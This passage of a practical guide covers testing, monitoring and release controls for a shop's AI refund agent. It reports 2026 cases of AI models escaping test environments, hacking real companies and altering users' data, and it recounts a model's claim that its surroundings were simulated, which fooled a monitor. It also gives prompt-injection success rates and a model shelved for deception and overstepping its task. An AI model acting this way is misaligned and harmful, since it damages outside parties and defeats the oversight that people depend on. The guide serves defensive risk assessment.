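A tester may save that work by running each ticket several times, but then the runs aren't independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tickets repeated ten times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the ticket, the shop has only 30 results and the rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. Usually the outcome depends partly on the ticket, so the upper limit is somewhere between 9.5 percent and the limit for 300 independent runs. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each set-up three times and acknowledge that this makes their margins of error too small. When they kept only one run of each, 3 of their 16 significant differences between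 instructions were no longer reliably significant.

Testers should also count the random tickets separately from the awkward and hostile ones. Difficult tickets reveal faults better, but a 10 percent failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often the agent would fail on an ordinary day.

No realistic test can confirm that an event is extremely rare. The shop guessed that the agent closes the wrong account once in five years, or once in about 1.8 million tickets. Confirming that rate at 95 percent confidence would take roughly 5.5 million runs without a wrong closure, which is 15 years of tickets. It is much easier to remove the permission and check that the database rejects the request.

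### Attackers and changed conditions

The calculation assumes that future tickets resemble the test tickets, but an attacker will write tickets that don't. If a hidden instruction works on one ticket in 1,000, an attacker who sends 3,000 tickets has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse the version that worked. In the Opus 4.6 card, the attack success rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th, or to 57.1 percent by the 200th with safeguards switched on.

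If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would have succeeded 86 percent of the time. The actual rise was much slower, presumably because some of the test scenarios were far harder to attack than others. The shop therefore can't use a single-attempt rate to work out how its agent will stand up to a persistent attacker, even by multiplying the odds over many attempts. It has to let testers keep trying, learn from each failure and change their approach, and then report how many attempts it took. If they never succeed, the shop has learned only that those testers couldn't do it in the time they had.

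Ordinary changes also invalidate the calculation. A thousand clean runs in October don't show how the agent will perform after a model update in November, or during the rush of returns after Christmas. The shop should restart the count after any change to the model, instructions or tools. It can still rerun the old tickets to check, at least, whether the new version fails where the old one passed.

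### When a test isn't what it seems

In 2026 several AI companies found that models had attacked real organisations during safety tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic described its first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

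Anthropic had found the fourth case by September, when it examined its cases in detail. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to find secret information on a fictional company's system. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so it did have access. The instructions also didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. It worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run.

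The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real, and published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and downloaded and changed its users' data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times and, between attempts, broke into an unrelated organisation's machine.

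Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to faulty operations, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now also blames the models for interpreting the evidence in a way that suited them and for pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The shop can make the same mistake by leaving a live payment key in its test copy, so it should never rely on telling the agent that the money isn't real.

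Telling the agent what it may access is more effective, though it doesn't replace isolation. Researchers reran part of the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. In the original version, the model acted against the real company in about 69 percent of reruns. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference, since Opus 4.7 had already identified it as real. A banner prohibiting access cut the rate to 23 percent, and the remaining activity was mostly reading. A firm note in the instructions cut the rate to zero.

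In these cases, the belief that nothing was real seems to have made behaviour worse. The usual worry about test awareness is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it notices a test, as Anthropic suspected in the simulated office. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In a separate set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newer models clearly did better, but they took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can say with confidence whether they would take such actions more or less often in a real system. The shop can reduce the problem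 by using real past tickets, with ordinary spelling mistakes and believable dates, because obviously invented customers show the agent that it is being tested.

The models in these tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. Anthropic found that one released model's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testing without safeguards is a fair way to examine a model, but to estimate what will happen to its customers, the shop has to run the agent with all its safeguards on.

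Tools can be unrealistic as well. In the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, the imitation databases returned everything they held, whatever the agent asked for. That is acceptable for counting attempts, but it can't show whether a narrower search would have protected anyone. If the shop's imitation payment service always returns "paid", the test won't show what the agent does when the real one pays the customer but fails to confirm it. The agent might well pay again. The test version should therefore copy the real service's delays, errors and limits.

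### Who does the grading?

A grader who checks only whether the database ends up in the right state will miss forbidden steps, as the τ-bench results showed. But a grader who reads the agent's reasoning can be persuaded by it. Anthropic tried one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it was given the reasoning, which presented everything as simulated, and about 50 percent when it was given only the instructions, the tool calls and their results. In another of the incidents, however, the monitor caught the problem only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was doing. It is safest to grade each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person review the runs where the grades differ.

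AI graders can be fairly accurate. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), one agreed with human experts on 97.6 percent of 250 runs. That is accurate enough to compare two agents that fail 20 and 40 percent of the time, but not to confirm a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If the refund agent failed at that rate, only about three of 3,000 runs would contain a real failure, while a grader with the same share of errors would grade about 72 runs incorrectly.

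The shop can check payments with a short program instead of an AI grader. The program can compare each refund with the order, the returns policy and the customer on the ticket, and it will give the same answer every time. The shop can keep the AI grader for the e-mails, where deciding whether what the agent told the customer was true takes judgment, and have a person check every failure the grader reports and a sample of the passes.

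## Set limits, approvals and monitoring, then decide on release

The shop now knows which of its agent's actions are dangerous, alone or in combination, and how to test them. It still has to choose controls and decide whether the agent may deal with real customers. Some controls work even if an attacker deceives the agent while nobody is watching. Others depend on someone noticing a problem in time. The shop should therefore start at the top of this table and move down for the risks that remain:

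| Control | For the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or narrow the permission | It can't close accounts or change customers' details, and it can open only the ticket customer's account | Someone restores the permission, or the agent finds another password |
| Cap the amount or rate | $200 per refund, no more than the order cost in total, and $8,000 a day for refunds that no employee has approved | Losses below the caps |
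| Make the action reversible | Software holds every refund until 10 the next morning, and staff can cancel it | Nobody looks before then |
| Require approval | An employee approves each refund above $100 | The employee approves a bad one |
| Monitor | Logs, alarms and a way to stop the agent | Harm done before anyone reacts |

An employee can take over the rare account freezes, but the agent needs the power to issue refunds, so the shop limits the possible loss with a daily cap. If 240 of the 300 daily refunds are for $100 or less and average $25, they total about $6,000 a day, and a cap of $8,000 leaves some room for busy days. Before Christmas, an employee can raise the cap for a day.

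The overnight delay hardly affects customers, since card refunds often take several days anyway. If someone notices in the afternoon that a policy update has gone wrong, the shop can cancel the whole day's queue. Customers expect quicker e-mail replies, so the shop doesn't delay those. Instead, the mail software sends them only to the address that was on file when the ticket arrived.

### Which refunds should a person check?

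An employee needs two minutes to open an order and compare it with the returns policy, since 30 seconds is enough only for a glance. At that rate, checking all 300 daily refunds takes ten hours, while checking only the 60 above $100 takes two. The $100 threshold also fits the shop's severity scale, where a loss above that amount scores 3 and the shop's rule for irreversible actions begins to apply.

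With the two-hour check, 240 refunds a day go out without human approval. The shop estimates that 20 of these a week are wrong, costing it $400 in total. Checking the rest would take another eight hours a day. If an employee costs $25 an hour, that would cost $1,400 a week, so the shop is better off accepting the losses.

By the same arithmetic, even the two-hour check doesn't pay for itself on ordinary days. It costs $350 a week and prevents at most one wrong $200 refund in that time. But a faulty update could make all 60 of a day's large refunds wrong, costing the shop up to $12,000. Preventing one such day every year and a half would cover the $150 weekly difference.

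A customer who learns about the threshold can stay under it by asking for $95. Staff should therefore also check a random 20 of the smaller refunds each day, which takes 40 minutes. In a month they will check 600 and, if the shop's estimate is right, find about seven mistakes.

### How carefully do people approve?

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless. If 1 percent of the shop's refunds are wrong, a reviewer who makes no mistakes would still approve 99 percent of them.

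The same post describes a better test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an employee with the order on the screen may well do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most approvals with an automated check. Still, 62 percent of Claude Code's actual users had turned off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

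If the shop's reviewer caught only 13.6 percent of wrong refunds, the two-hour check would stop about seven of the 52 wrong $200 refunds in a year, saving $1,400 instead of $10,400. The check would still be useful on a day when all 60 large refunds were wrong, because the reviewer would reject about eight, which should be enough to raise the alarm.

The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

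Automated reviewers do worse on less obvious cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

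The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would interrupt about five of the refund agent's 1,300 daily refunds and e-mails. The shop could reasonably have an AI reviewer check e-mails, an ordinary program compare every refund with the order and the returns policy, and a person review large refunds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

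### What the reviewer needs to see

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. Part of the reason may be that people have more opinions about a plan. But it also suggests that they pay more attention to a whole decision than to a series of small ones. The shop's reviewer should therefore get one screen per refund, showing:

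- who logged in to submit the ticket, and what they wrote
- the order, the delivery record and any earlier refunds
- the part of the returns policy that applies
- the exact amount and the account that will receive it
- how long staff can still cancel the payment.

These facts should come from the shop's own records. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, a mistake in it will look like a good reason to pay. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw only short descriptions did badly. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer, which was less accurate when it could read both the explanations and the tools' results. The shop could hide the agent's reasons until the employee has made a first decision.

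Reviewers must also be free to reject a refund. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight only for high-risk systems, but in any system an approval means little if the reviewer has a quota to meet. Besides approving or rejecting, reviewers should have a third option, such as asking the customer for a photo. If nobody answers a request, the refund should stay unpaid. Reviewers' attention seems to fall after dozens of requests, so two employees could split the work and check 30 refunds each.

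The shop can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by adding one obviously wrong refund to the queue each day, set up so that the payment software will never pay it. If staff miss more than a few in a month, the shop should change the review screen or the workload before blaming them.

People can also reserve manual approval for work that affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automated check for all his own code but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's changes.

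### What to log and when to stop the agent

For each tool call, the shop should log the details, the result, the ticket and the customer. The log should also include the version of the model and instructions, any notes the agent read from memory, any attempt the software blocked, and the name of anyone who approved the action. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Because the log contains personal data, the shop should decide when to delete it.

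A payment log doesn't include valid claims that the agent refused, so staff should read ten refusals a day, which takes 20 minutes, and compare results between customer groups every month. Approvals, random checks and these reviews take three hours of work a day in total.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly adjusted alarms may overwhelm the people who receive them. The shop's alarms therefore have to allow for normal mistakes. The agent tries to open the wrong account about once a day, and the software now blocks these attempts. If the attempts are independent, a rule that stops the agent after three in a day would stop it about 29 times a year by chance. A limit of five would stop it once or twice a year.

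Claude Code escalates to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The refund agent could similarly pass a ticket to staff after three blocked actions on it.

To stop the agent, the software should revoke its payment and mail credentials and freeze the refund queue. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, as Replit's customer found. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the halting system fails. Similarly, the shop's payment service should refuse refunds whenever the log isn't working.

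Speed matters less for the shop, since its agent makes only about two tool calls in 35 seconds, but people may take much longer to notice a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned only a week later that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a week, the refund agent could pay out $56,000 in small refunds without exceeding its daily cap. The alarm should therefore sound whenever the total reaches the cap and go to a named person, including at weekends.

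### Which changes reopen the assessment?

The leading AI companies' safety policies commonly say when to repeat evaluations, including after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if a new integration increases the risk. A shop can use similar triggers and decide in advance what to repeat:

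| Change | What the shop repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version | All tests, then a trial on a small share of tickets |
| New tool, permission or second agent | The inventory, the scores and the search for dangerous combinations, then tests that use the new access |
| New group of users, such as business customers with $5,000 orders | Severity and likelihood scores, tests with their kinds of tickets, and the comparison between groups |
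| New wording in the instructions | The old test tickets, and the legal check if the task has changed |
| No known change for six months | The comparison of permissions with the inventory, and the decision to accept the remaining risk |

The shop may not hear about a new model version unless its contract requires the supplier to announce one. Until it has finished testing the new version, the shop should keep the old one or limit the agent to drafting replies.

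### Release in stages

AI companies have begun to hold back models because of how the models act. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was scrapping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back for directions.

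If a model that works alone habitually exceeds its task, that is a good reason not to release it, however many tasks it completes. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. An assessor who looked only at results might have recommended releasing it.

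The case is less helpful for deciding how bad a test result has to be to halt a release. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not said publicly what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation" (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Barez welcomed the decision to halt the roll-out but wanted independent oversight, and warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem. By 18 November, EconoTimes was already reporting on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

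That day OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for three stages: research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company tests the model further and examines the alerts from internal use.

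It is too early to know how well these reviews work. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards. But a review before each stage is sensible, and the shop can do the same on a smaller scale:

1. For two weeks, the agent handles 100 tickets a day but only drafts its actions. Staff make the payments and send the e-mails.
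2. For the next 30 days, the agent acts on 100 tickets a day, and an employee approves every refund. With about 30 refunds a day, this takes an hour.
3. The agent handles all tickets under the full set of controls.

The 30-day trial covers 3,000 tickets and about 900 refunds. If the shop's estimate of 1 percent is right, the agent will propose about nine wrong refunds. If it proposes 20, the estimate was almost certainly too low, and the shop should find out why before it continues.

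### The refund agent's final record

Suppose the trial goes as expected. The shop then completes this record:

| What could go wrong | Main controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| A refund of up to $100 is wrong | Program compares it with the order; overnight delay; daily cap; random checks | About 20 a week, costing $400, and up to $8,000 on a bad day |
| A refund above $100 is wrong | The program and the delay, plus an employee's approval | Up to one a week, costing $200, and up to $12,000 on a bad day if the reviewer approves all 60 |
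| A stranger receives a customer's data | One account per ticket; address on file only | Someone has stolen the customer's password or reads the customer's e-mail; less than once a year (guess) |
| The agent closes or changes an account | Permission removed | None unless the agent regains access; weekly check of settings |
| The agent turns down a valid claim | Appeal to staff; ten refusals checked a day | One in 50 refusals during the trial |
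| The agent treats one group of customers worse | Monthly comparison of results | Unfair treatment may last a month before anyone sees it |

The figures are invented, like the agent. The shop doesn't yet know how many wrong refunds the program will catch, so the record assumes that it catches none. The rest of the record contains the decision and its conditions:

- **Decision:** release to all customers, with the limits above.
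- **Accepted by:** the head of operations, by name and with a date, for expected refund losses of up to $31,200 a year.
- **Customers' losses:** the shop compensates any customer whom the agent harms.
- **Stop the agent at once if:** it discloses a customer's data to a stranger, any action gets past a limit, or the log fails.
- **Stop refunds, but let it answer questions, if:** unapproved refunds reach the daily cap without an obvious cause, or the software blocks five attempts in a day to open another customer's account.
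- **Withdraw it until a new assessment if:** more than 2 percent of the small refunds in a monthly check are wrong, or one group gets fewer refunds for equally good claims and the shop can't correct this within a week.
- **Next review:** in six months, or after any change that reopens the assessment.

The person who accepts the risk should not be the person who built the agent, and should have the authority to switch it off and a budget that pays for its mistakes. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. The head of operations can accept a loss of the shop's money but can't accept a loss on a customer's behalf, so the record includes compensation.

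### What the controls cost

Safety reviews delay releases. OpenAI says that its stricter evidence requirements slow releases but make it more confident about going ahead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports 20 percent extra computing during development and predicts that businesses will wait longer for new agents. The refund agent reaches most customers about six weeks later than it otherwise would, and employees must keep answering 900 tickets a day in the meantime.

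Too many approvals also make an agent less useful. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the teams that chose it may differ in other ways. If the shop required approval for every e-mail and refund, it would lose much of the agent's benefit.

The three hours of daily checks are less than 4 percent of the 83 hours that staff would need to handle 1,000 tickets by hand, at five minutes per ticket. A shop with 20 tickets a day has about six refunds, and one person can check them all in 12 minutes. But the shop would need 150 days to collect the 3,000 tickets for the trial, and it still has to make an inventory and test the limits. A small firm should rely more on narrow permissions and drafts, which don't require much data, and expect its supplier to provide test results.

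Some assessments produce only paperwork. OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues training its most advanced models, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases (evidence-based arguments about risk) as an aspiration. A manager can check whether an assessment had any practical effect by comparing the agent's settings before and after it. The refund agent, for example, can no longer close accounts or change customers' details, and it can open one account per ticket instead of 50,000. If no setting has changed and nobody can name a test result that would have delayed the release, the manager should question whether the assessment was useful. The record should also give the date someone last tried to break each limit.
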